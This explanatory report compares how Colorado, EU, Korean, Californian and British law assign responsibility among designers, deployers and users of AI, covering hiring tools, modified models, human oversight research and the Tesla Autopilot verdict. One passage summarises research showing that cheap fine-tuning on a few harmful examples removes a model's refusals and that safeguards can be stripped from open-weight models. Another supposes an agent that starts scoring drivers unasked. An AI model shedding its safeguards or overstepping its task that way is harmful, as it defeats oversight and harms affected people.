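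South Korea's AI Basic Act distinguishes less sharply between the parties. AI developers and businesses that build AI into their products or services have the same duties for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that assess job applicants. These duties cover risk management, explanations, user protection, human oversight and records. The software firm clearly has them, and a recruitment agency that sells AI screening as a service might too. An employer that only uses the tool for its own vacancies probably does not, because it offers no AI product or service.

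### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that was closer to the EU's approach. It required both designers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. It also required deployers to run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact every year, using documents from the designer. After one postponement, the act was due to apply from 30 June 2026, but the legislature replaced it that May.

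| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designer | Reasonable care; documents for deployers | Documents and notices of updates for deployers |
| Deployer | Reasonable care; risk-management programme; yearly impact assessment | Notice before use; explanation after an adverse decision; human review |
| Benefit of complying | Presumption that the company used reasonable care | No defence under other laws |
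| Status in December 2026 | Never applied | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

The software firm must now give employers a description of the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and categories of training data, along with instructions for use and human review. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool, and can do so through a prominent link or public notice. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must explain in plain language what part the tool played.

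The applicant can then ask the employer to correct wrong facts and to have a person reconsider the decision. That person must have training, the authority to change the decision and access to the main evidence, and can't simply accept the ranking. This could protect applicants, because somebody would have to read the application. But the employer only has to provide a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer that has rejected 5,000 people may argue that thousands of reviews would cost too much. The right to correct data also doesn't cover the score.

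If a rejected applicant sues for discrimination, the Colorado General Assembly's act has the court divide fault between designer and deployer according to how much each contributed. The designer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the designer intended, marketed or agreed to. Contracts between the two generally can't make one pay for the other's discriminatory conduct. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes an earlier proposal that came closer to putting all the liability on one party. The designer would have been liable if the deployer used the tool as designed, and the deployer if it had modified or misused the tool. The final version is better suited to cases in which a biased score and a careless recruiter both contributed to the rejection.

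### Arguments over the change

The case for replacing the 2024 act was mainly about cost and uncertainty. Governor Jared Polis criticised its "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine, industry pushed back strongly. A duty of reasonable care can be hard to follow when nobody has established what careful design of a hiring tool involves. It is much easier to tell whether an employer sent a notice on time. The new act also gives applicants useful information without requiring every employer to write a yearly assessment that may go unread.

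The main objection is that nobody has to look for discrimination any more. Under the act, the software firm must disclose the limitations it knows about but doesn't have to test for others, which gives it a reason not to test. The burden also shifts to rejected applicants, who have to read the notice, suspect a mistake and ask for a review.

Companies also lost the 2024 act's presumption that they had used reasonable care if they did the required work, which would have reduced their legal risk. Under the new act, compliance is no defence to a claim under any other law.

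There is no evidence from practice about which act would work better, because the first never applied and the second hasn't started. Only the Colorado attorney general can enforce the new act. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be corrected, he must usually give the company 60 days to correct it before he can sue. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. With so little extra staff, the department will probably find few violations unless applicants complain.

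The attorney general must also write rules that settle some important details. At the public hearing on 26 October, EPIC, a US privacy group, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Business groups think the same draft is too strict. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains, among other things, that the department hasn't published an estimate of what the rules would cost.

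The two sides' disagreement matters most for decisions that a person makes with a tool's help. The act applies only if the tool's output "materially influences" a decision. Under the draft rules, the department would presume this if a recruiter saw an applicant's ranking and reached a decision consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that the presumption would also cover a recruiter who studied the application and independently agreed with the ranking. Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, but the employer could rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Without any presumption, an applicant would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking.

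California's rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January, have a narrower test. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only when a business uses a tool's output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A Californian employer can therefore avoid the rules by having recruiters who meet these conditions review applications. In Colorado, the same employer would still have to explain a rejection if the tool's ranking had affected it. Colorado's act also applies to companies of any size, while California's rules cover only businesses that are fairly large or handle a lot of personal data.

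### The lawsuit against Colorado

The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 act. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company argues that developing a model is an "expressive act" protected as free speech by the US Constitution. It argues that a duty to prevent discrimination would force it to change its training data and its instructions to the model to suit the state's opinions. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* adds that the company also considers the act too vague and says it burdens trade between states. The US Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, arguing that the act "compels discrimination".

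Three days later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) put the case on hold. Its order bars the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 act, or any replacement from the same legislative session, until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. As worded, the order also prevents him from ever penalising violations that occur before that date.

xAI's deadline for that request is unclear. The order gives the company 28 days after the adoption of final rules for the 2024 act "or any legislation that may replace or amend" it. Davis Wright Tremaine takes this to mean 28 days after the new act, which would make the deadline 11 June. It could also mean 28 days after the final rules for the new act. The attorney general has until 1 January to adopt those, so the deadline could then be as late as 29 January. If the court still hasn't ruled when the act takes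 effect, companies will have duties that the state can't yet enforce.

Even without the order, enforcement would probably start slowly. In a joint motion quoted by StateScoop (2026), the attorney general said he didn't intend to enforce either act until the rulemaking was over. According to the cover letter to the October draft, enforcement will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw wants a binding grace period instead, because a policy statement doesn't stop the attorney general from changing his mind.

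The new act has probably weakened xAI's case. It drops the duty of care that would supposedly have forced the company to redesign its models. A general-purpose chatbot also falls outside the act if its usage policy forbids using it for decisions about things like jobs or housing and nobody markets or configures it for them. xAI could still object to the disclosure duties. It has already challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A trial court refused to suspend that law, and xAI appealed.

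### When only the designer knows

Suppose the software firm's tests show that its tool ranks applicants with foreign names too low, and the firm hasn't told the employer. The employer could look for the problem in its own results, but it may have too few applicants to find it. Say 100 people apply for a job, ten of them have foreign names, and the employer interviews the top ten in the ranking. Even if names made no difference and all the applicants were equally good, there would be about a one-in-three chance that nobody with a foreign name got an interview, so that result alone would be weak evidence of a problem.

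The software firm can learn much more. With 200 customers like this one, it could examine 2,000 applicants with foreign names and would expect about 200 to get interviews. If only 100 did, chance would be very unlikely to explain the shortfall. This is a strong reason to make the designer responsible for monitoring after the sale, as the EU does, although the firm may need its customers to share their results.

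In the EU, the firm would have to correct the bias or at least reduce it to an acceptable level. The instructions would also have to mention known circumstances that could endanger applicants' rights. Article 10 requires the firm to examine its data for bias, so it could not avoid these duties by not looking. If the bias came from the underlying model, the firm could use its written agreement with the model maker to demand information and access for testing, provided it had negotiated good terms.

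The employer's duties depend largely on what the designer has told it. It monitors the tool using the designer's instructions, and a city council takes the designer's information into account when it assesses the effect on fundamental rights. If the instructions don't mention that the tool is biased, the employer could do everything Article 26 of the AI Act requires and still turn away good applicants for months. It would be unfair to blame the employer for breaking the Act, but these duties protect applicants only if the designer is honest or an authority checks the designer's work.

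Under Colorado's act, the bias could more easily stay hidden. The firm doesn't have to run the test, though it must disclose any bias it finds as a known limitation. The employer has to give a rejected applicant only the details about the tool and the data that it received from the firm. Both the firm and the employer can also withhold trade secrets if they tell the recipient that they have left something out. So the applicant may learn little more than that some information was withheld.

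The right to human review gives the employer some reason to question the software firm. A review counts as "meaningful" only if the reviewer has enough information to understand the tool's important limitations and the main factors behind its output. An employer that can't get this information from the firm can't offer a meaningful review. A large employer could threaten to buy another product, but a small one may have little choice. Either could claim that further enquiries weren't commercially reasonable.

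Colorado's draft rules would put more pressure on deployers by making them name the sources of the personal data behind a decision, including particular data brokers, schools and former employers. The rules would presume that a deployer knows the sources used by its vendors, and even by the vendors' data brokers. That would encourage employers to demand the information from vendors before they buy. Crenshaw argues that companies with many suppliers couldn't trace all these sources, and wants them to have to identify only the categories of source, or at most whoever supplied the data directly.

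The presumption seems hard to reconcile with the act, which limits this disclosure to what the developer has passed on. It would also do little about bias based on names. An applicant might learn that the tool took her employment history from a particular database, but not that it lowered her score because of her name.

Another draft rule could help more, because it would treat an applicant's final rank or score as personal data that the deployer must hand over on request. One person's rank proves very little, but if several hundred applicants shared theirs with a union or a researcher, there would be enough data for the comparison that a single employer's ten applicants can't support. Crenshaw warns that competitors or fraudsters could use the scores to figure out how a model works. He asks the department to require disclosure of only the categories of data behind a score, which would make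 that comparison impossible.

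## When changing a system makes someone its designer

An employer that uses the hiring tool as supplied has only a deployer's duties. But under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, it can become the tool's designer without writing any code. It would then be responsible for the conformity assessment, the technical documentation and everything else the act requires of designers.

### Three ways to become the designer

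Osborne Clarke's marked-up text gives the article as amended in July 2026. A deployer, distributor, importer or any other party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system is still high-risk afterwards
- changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk

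A related rule covers physical products. A company that sells a lift with an AI safety component under its own name counts as the component's provider, even if someone else built the component.

A change is a "substantial modification" only if the designer didn't foresee or plan for it in the original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on data and accuracy, or alter the intended purpose that the designer assessed.

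*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, traces this definition to older EU product safety rules. Roughly, those rules treat a change as substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises the risk beyond what the original assessment covered. Software updates can count as maintenance if the product still complies. AI updates are harder to classify because they can make a tool more accurate on average but less accurate for one group.

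The original designer strongly influences who carries these duties later. If the software firm's assessment allows customers to retrain the tool within stated limits, those who stay within them remain deployers. If the firm assesses only the tool as sold, a customer who retrains it may become a designer.

A system can also change a great deal through updates that are each too small to count as a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office could consider checking periodically whether such updates have added up to one. Otherwise, it wants routine updates to stay outside the rule so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. That concern is reasonable, but Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series of papers, and they would benefit from a narrow rule.

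### What the original designer must hand over

Once the employer becomes the designer, the software firm is no longer the provider of that particular system. It must still cooperate closely with the employer. The July amendment specified what this includes, where relevant:

- enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies
- the system's known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

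The firm can still protect its trade secrets, so the two companies may disagree about how much documentation is enough. The firm may not even know it has to help. CERRE points out that the act doesn't appear to require anyone who modifies a system to tell its original designer.

The original designer has no duty to help if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The supplier of a general chatbot can use this exception, but the software firm can't, because its tool was high-risk from the start.

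A single line in the terms of service may not be enough to exclude high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its supplier presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion wouldn't work if the supplier's advertisements showed the chatbot ranking applicants. The draft concerns classification rather than the duty to help, and even the final version won't be binding. In May the Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

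Making a supplier support a use it had plainly forbidden would be unfair, but the exception also lets suppliers leave the hardest work to their customers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that some software suppliers in the United States have shifted risk management onto users, which can work badly when those users have little practical control.

### Component suppliers and open models

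The software firm needs a written agreement with its model maker because the designer of a high-risk system needs one with every company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it.

Suppliers that make their components publicly available under a free and open-source licence don't need an agreement with the firms that use them. For example, a volunteer who publishes a program for extracting text from CVs doesn't have to sign anything. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, so the maker of a free, open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) does need an agreement.

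The agreement will be awkward to arrange, because the software firm can download the weights without contacting the model maker, and the maker may not answer its emails. Article 53 usually exempts open-source makers from documenting their models for such firms, so the agreement might have to cover information that the maker never had to write down.

When a company uploads an open-weight model it developed to a hosting website, the company is the model's provider, not the website. However, if the company clearly excluded the EU market and a software firm still built the model into a product sold in the EU, the European Commission (2025) would treat the software firm as the model's provider. The firm would then have to document training that it didn't carry out.

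### When a modified model counts as a new one

The act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the modifier as the provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that takes more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original model.

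Suppose the original model has 200 billion weights and its maker trained it on 25 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The software firm then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on a million job applications of 1,000 tokens each. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token.

| | Calculation | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original training | 6 × 200 billion × 25 trillion | 3 × 10^25 |
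| Threshold | one third of the original training | 1 × 10^25 |
| The firm's fine-tuning | 6 × 200 billion × 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 |

The firm has used 0.004% of the original computation, which is far below the threshold. It would need more than 8 billion applications to reach the threshold.

If the firm doesn't know how much computation the original took and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of a fixed number. That number is 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk, which gives a threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24, and 10^23 for other general-purpose models, which gives about 3.3 × 10^22. Oddly, a company that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the model in the example would become a provider if the original maker had kept its figure secret, but not if it had published it.

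A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties for such models.

The one-third test still appears to be the European Commission's position. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats it, and the Commission's own page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for guidelines on these models but describes the same 10^23 threshold. The fixed threshold for systemic risk is less settled. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, and that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so.

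The main objection to the test is that a very cheap modification can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, after which it answered many harmful requests that it had previously refused. Other changes, such as removing the filters around a model, require no training.

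The guidelines leave some room for such cases, because the threshold is only "indicative" and the actual test is whether the model has changed significantly. The FAQ is less flexible and states that modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed one third. The threshold is useful because a small company can check it before starting work, whereas measuring every change in a model's behaviour would be expensive. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

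The Commission reasons in part that the original maker can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the maker should anticipate smaller ones, including the removal of safeguards, which can take little computation. Even so, someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and republishes it will probably have none of a model maker's duties. The rules for high-risk systems cover such changes better, because they define a substantial modification by what it does, not by how much computation it takes.

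### An employer puts its name on the tool

If the employer replaces the software firm's name on the hiring tool with its own, the employer becomes the designer, even though the tool works as before. It is then responsible for training data it has never seen, although it can demand the firm's documentation.

The employer may be able to avoid this by contract, because the rule on names applies "without prejudice to" agreements that allocate the duties differently. The employer should therefore get the software firm to agree in writing to keep those duties. The wording leaves unclear whether an authority could still pursue the employer if the firm neglected them.

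### An employer retrains the tool

Suppose the employer retrains the tool on ten years of its own hiring records. The software firm might have planned for this in its assessment, provided the tool's accuracy for each group stays within two percentage points of the tested level. If the retrained tool meets that condition, the employer is still a deployer.

If retraining wasn't planned for in the assessment, the employer probably becomes the designer. Hiring records can carry past managers' prejudices into the scores, which would affect compliance with the requirements on data and bias. It is unclear how large the effect must be for the employer to become the designer. CERRE suggests counting changes that significantly affect performance, bias or robustness, but the employer would have to test the retrained tool to find out whether the retraining had such an effect.

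CERRE considers a retailer that starts using a hiring tool to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment covered none of them. Routine retraining on the past year's applications and changing the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page are harder to classify. A vendor that replaces the underlying model remains the designer but may need a new conformity assessment.

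### An employer ranks applicants with a chatbot

An employer might instead paste 100 applications into a general chatbot and interview the ten people it ranks highest. Who becomes the designer then depends on what the supplier has written about the chatbot.

If the supplier consistently excluded hiring decisions, the employer has changed the chatbot's purpose and become its designer. The duty to cooperate then doesn't require the supplier to hand over anything. The supplier might still have to help as a component supplier, because the duty on component suppliers has no exception for forbidden uses, but CERRE considers the overlap between the two duties unclear. Without such help, the employer would have to assess a product it can't inspect, which for most employers amounts to a ban on ranking applicants with the chatbot.

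If the supplier didn't exclude hiring, the chatbot would already be high-risk under the draft guidelines. The supplier would then be the designer and the employer only a deployer. This gives suppliers a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses everywhere.

CERRE is less sure about recruiters who rank applicants themselves but ask the chatbot to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. According to Mayer Brown, the draft guidelines would exempt output that only prepares a human decision, but not a specific recommendation or evaluation. The exemption would therefore probably cover a plain summary but not a comparison that favours one candidate.

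### An AI agent chooses its own tools

Now suppose the employer asks an AI agent to fill a vacancy. The agent chooses one company's service to read CVs, another's to score them and a third's to analyse video interviews, and it may choose different ones next time.

The employer chose hiring as the purpose, so the outcome is formally the same as with the chatbot. The employer is the designer of the combined system if the agent's supplier properly excluded hiring; otherwise, the supplier is. A company that sells a scoring service specifically for hiring is also the designer of that service.

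Whoever counts as the designer will struggle to meet the designer's obligations. The conformity assessment has to come before use, but this system doesn't exist until the agent assembles it. The designer also needs a written agreement with every supplier, and it won't have one with a company the agent has only just found. The safest solution is to restrict the agent to a fixed list of tools, sign agreements with their suppliers and assess the combinations in advance, though this makes the agent less flexible.

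Assessing each AI system separately wouldn't be enough. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. A planned update to the rating system could make the alarms less reliable, even though nobody had changed the alarm system and neither system had undergone a substantial modification.

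Responsibility is harder still to assign when nobody chose a high-risk purpose. An employer might ask an AI agent to reduce late deliveries, and the agent might start scoring drivers and reallocating their shifts. CERRE argues that Article 25 is poorly suited to such cases because it assumes somebody decided to change the purpose. CERRE wants the Commission to clarify how the agent's supplier and the operator should share responsibility, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into designers.

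Gardhouse and colleagues think the draft guidelines already provide "much-needed clarity", since a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk unless its supplier excludes high-risk uses throughout its materials. On that reading, the supplier of an unrestricted agent would be the designer even if nobody had asked the agent to score drivers. They also think the amended duty to cooperate partly addresses the designer's lack of information. But they are more pessimistic about the act as a whole than CERRE, which mainly wants better guidance. They argue that disclosure by providers can't adequately solve the problem of responsibility split among many companies, and that policymakers need to change course.

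*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system, from the computing hardware to the records of its conduct. Being recorded as the owner of the finished system wouldn't by itself make a company responsible for layers it can't control. This is fairer to an employer that can't inspect the agent's tools, but a rejected applicant might then have to work out which layer failed. Article 25 avoids that by making one party the designer of the whole system.

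*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) focuses more on what the duties require than on who holds them. It argues that transparency duties extend to everyone whose rights or interests an agent's actions affect. In the hiring example, that could include a former manager whom the agent emailed for a reference. The paper acknowledges that finding and notifying all these people would be difficult. The European Commission calls its own views on regulating agents "only preliminary".

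## What can be required of the end user

The recruiter who uses the hiring tool has no duties of her own under the EU's AI Act. The act puts its duties on "operators", which in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text covers providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and representatives. She is none of these while she acts for her employer. But the act depends on people like her, because the employer must appoint someone to oversee the tool, and she may be the only person who sees both the ranking and the applications.

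### Three people called users

Arguments about what "users" should do often mix up three kinds of people. A recruiter operates a system that somebody else chose, and her employer can train, instruct and discipline her. A private individual who uses a chatbot at home chose it himself and has nobody to train him. The EU AI Act also applies to affected persons in the EU, such as a rejected job applicant, but it would make little sense to require her to check a system she can't use.

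The private user of an AI system can also be the person it harms. If someone follows a chatbot's bad medical advice, for example, a duty to check the answer would mainly require him to protect himself.

The recruiter's own obligations come from her employment contract, which can work against oversight if her manager wants the vacancy filled quickly. The act lets EU countries and collective agreements give workers stronger protection where employers use AI, so a union could negotiate a rule against disciplining anyone for overriding the ranking.

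### Private use

The EU act exempts "purely personal non-professional" use from a deployer's duties. The article containing this exemption gives no reason for it, but some are fairly obvious. Duties such as keeping logs and appointing trained overseers suit organisations. To enforce them against households, officials would have to look into people's homes and private messages, where they would mostly find nothing wrong. Designers of high-risk systems must also allow for foreseeable misuse, so they already have to plan for many of the mistakes ordinary people make.

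The exemption depends on who uses the system, even if the harm falls on someone else. Suppose a family asks a chatbot to rank applicants for a nanny job. An agency that did this would be a deployer, but the family might be exempt. An applicant would lose the same job to a biased ranking in either case. It is unclear whether hiring a household employee is "purely personal".

Other laws still apply to private users. Fraud, threats and defamation are unlawful whatever tool someone uses to commit them. EU data protection law has its own exemption for household activities, but in 2003 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't cover a woman who published details about her colleagues on a public website. These laws mostly punish people for what they do to others and don't require them to test or supervise an AI system first.

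Terms of service go further, because a supplier can forbid uses that are legal. The usual penalty is the loss of an account, which a supplier can impose quickly and without a court. But the supplier also writes the rules and decides how hard to look for violations. The penalty doesn't work against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because they don't need an account.

China regulates individuals more directly. Its measures on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, require anyone who posts such content online to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. They also forbid individuals from maliciously removing, altering, forging or hiding the labels. A service can give a user unlabelled content on request, but it must first explain the user's labelling duty in the user agreement and then keep records for at least six months.

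It is reasonable to require people to declare when a video they post is AI-generated, because they usually know and can declare it in seconds. This duty is hard to enforce against people who want to deceive, so the measures also require platforms to look for signs of AI generation. Requiring private users to check whether a model is biased would be much less reasonable, because they have neither the data nor the skills.

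### Whether a human overseer makes a system safe

The argument for human oversight is that a person who can reject a machine's output will stop its mistakes before they do harm. For that to work, the person must notice the mistake, be able to determine the right answer, and have the time and authority to act on it.

Some mistakes are easy to notice. If the hiring tool reads ten years in a job as ten days, a recruiter who opens the application will see it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives other cases where oversight worked, including child welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. But a bias against foreign names is a pattern across many decisions, and even a careful recruiter may see too few applications to notice it.

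Experts can find it difficult to judge a case independently once they have seen a machine's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The drop was much larger for inexperienced radiologists, from 80% to 20%.

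If an employer receives 5,000 applications and a recruiter spends three minutes on each, she needs 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. The employer probably bought the screening tool to avoid that work. The employer could have her check a random sample instead, which would show how often the tool makes obvious errors but would leave most mistakes uncorrected.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). It first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and decide how much borrowed money to return, and used the results to train models that predicted performance. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom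 to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their choices had performed.

About a third of the professionals chose alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from a "generic" system that used both, strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers warned the professionals that relying on the generic system could lead them to discriminate.

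Professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Those who chose without either system tended to favour women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair system, while those who used the generic system favoured men. The generic system also biased choices against Italians, and the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

However, the professionals ignored much of the systems' useful advice. Even when a system's overall grade favoured one applicant by two points, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either system. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals still absorbed some of the prejudice.

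The experiment rewarded people for picking good performers, and the generic hiring model was more accurate than the fair one (91% against 85%), so they had a financial reason to accept the generic model's bias. The stakes were also small, around €6 for each hiring professional, and nobody's career depended on the choice. But real recruiters have targets to meet too. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, which suggests that formal authority to override a system may not be enough. They wanted more guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well.

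People followed biased advice much more closely in a University of Washington experiment. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased AI recommendations (HCAMag, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues reported that their participants favoured the same racial group as the system up to 90% of the time.

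The study's design may explain much of the difference. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little reason to overrule the system on any single choice. A biased tool also does harm most easily in this situation, because each decision looks defensible. HCAMag reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations.

People sometimes trust a system too much and sometimes too little, but oversight requires them to reject its bad advice and keep the good. Explaining the system to them may not help. In an experiment described by The Parliament Magazine, people received an explanation of how an algorithm worked and practised with it for several rounds, but they still didn't learn to disregard its poor recommendations.

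The legal scholar Ben Green made a similar case in 2022, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of a human check gives governments an excuse to use faulty algorithms. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that any proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

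The Parliament Magazine piece proposed that the EU act should require tests of human oversight. To run one, an employer could mix applications with known scoring errors into the recruiter's normal work and count how many she catches. If she catches two out of 20, her approval is weak evidence that a score is correct. The test wouldn't measure whether she could detect a bias across hundreds of applicants.

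### The moral crumple zone

If oversight often fails, the overseer may be blamed for errors she had little chance of preventing. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where automated systems gave operators confusing information.

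In 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to US safety investigators, the car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept misclassifying her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the automated system was driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

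But the Tempe driver's job was to watch the road, and she could probably have prevented the death by doing so. The most important reply to Elish is that the nearest person is sometimes at fault. Overseers who could never be blamed would also have less reason to pay attention. Elish's cases illustrate a danger, but they don't show how often operators get more blame than they deserve. Measuring that would first require establishing how much blame they deserve.

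Some experimental evidence supports Elish's view. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both did, people blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automated cars, and that national rules might therefore be needed.

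Employers can also have a legal incentive to keep a human in the process, as under California's rules on automated decisions. When a recruiter is involved, the company has fewer duties and the recruiter becomes the obvious person to blame.

### Who is the driver in Britain

Driving is the clearest case because legislators have had to decide exactly when a person stops being responsible. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers only cars that can drive themselves safely and legally without anyone watching the road in case they need to intervene. A car that needs a person to keep watching fails this "self-driving test", and the person at the wheel has an ordinary driver's responsibilities.

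For cars that pass, the act divides responsibility as follows:

| Party | Main responsibility |
| --- | --- |
| Authorised self-driving entity | Making sure the car continues to pass the self-driving test |
| Licensed operator, for journeys with nobody in charge on board | Detecting and responding to problems during the journey |
| User-in-charge | Taking control when the car demands it, and matters such as the car's condition |

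The authorised entity must be reputable, financially sound and competent. Ministers can suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation after a single traffic infraction. The sanction for bad automated driving therefore falls on the company that can correct the software.

The "user-in-charge" is someone in the car who could take control but isn't controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is on. Under Part 2 of the act, this person commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. The immunity still applies if the car causes an offence just as the person takes over, unless their own careless driving also contributed.

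The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a badly parked car that the user chooses to leave. The user also loses it by deliberately tampering with the equipment so that the feature works where it isn't authorised. Someone who starts the feature when the car is obviously in a dangerous state commits a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if another person dies.

The most important limit concerns the "transition demand", a signal that the user must take control within a set period. Ministers must set requirements designed to ensure that any lawful user, including a disabled user, can perceive the signal and has enough time to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely during that period, give another alert at the end, and deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

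Suppose the user has fallen asleep and misses the demand. He loses his immunity once the period ends, but he can regain it if the car then runs a red light because it failed to deal safely with his lack of response. He needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, after which the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. He must, however, prove that he was the user-in-charge at the time, and he may need records from the car to do so.

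This is a much more realistic demand than constant supervision. The user has to respond to an obvious alarm, and the car has to handle the situation if he doesn't. It still assumes that someone who has been reading or watching a film can understand the traffic quickly enough to drive, and the act doesn't specify how many seconds that takes. The immunity covers criminal offences, so it doesn't settle who compensates a victim.

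The immunity was not in force when the act became law in May 2024. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full act in the second half of 2027.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Many cars on the road today need constant supervision, so the British immunity wouldn't help their drivers. George McGee was driving one of them, a 2019 Tesla Model S, in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. Its Autopilot could steer and control speed, but Tesla told drivers to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides, aged 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

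In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that McGee wasn't a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. CBT News reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies a total loss of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

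The plaintiffs argued that Tesla relied on drivers' attention without doing enough to secure it. In their view, the car should have done three more things:

- prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for
- used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- braked automatically for obstacles outside its lane
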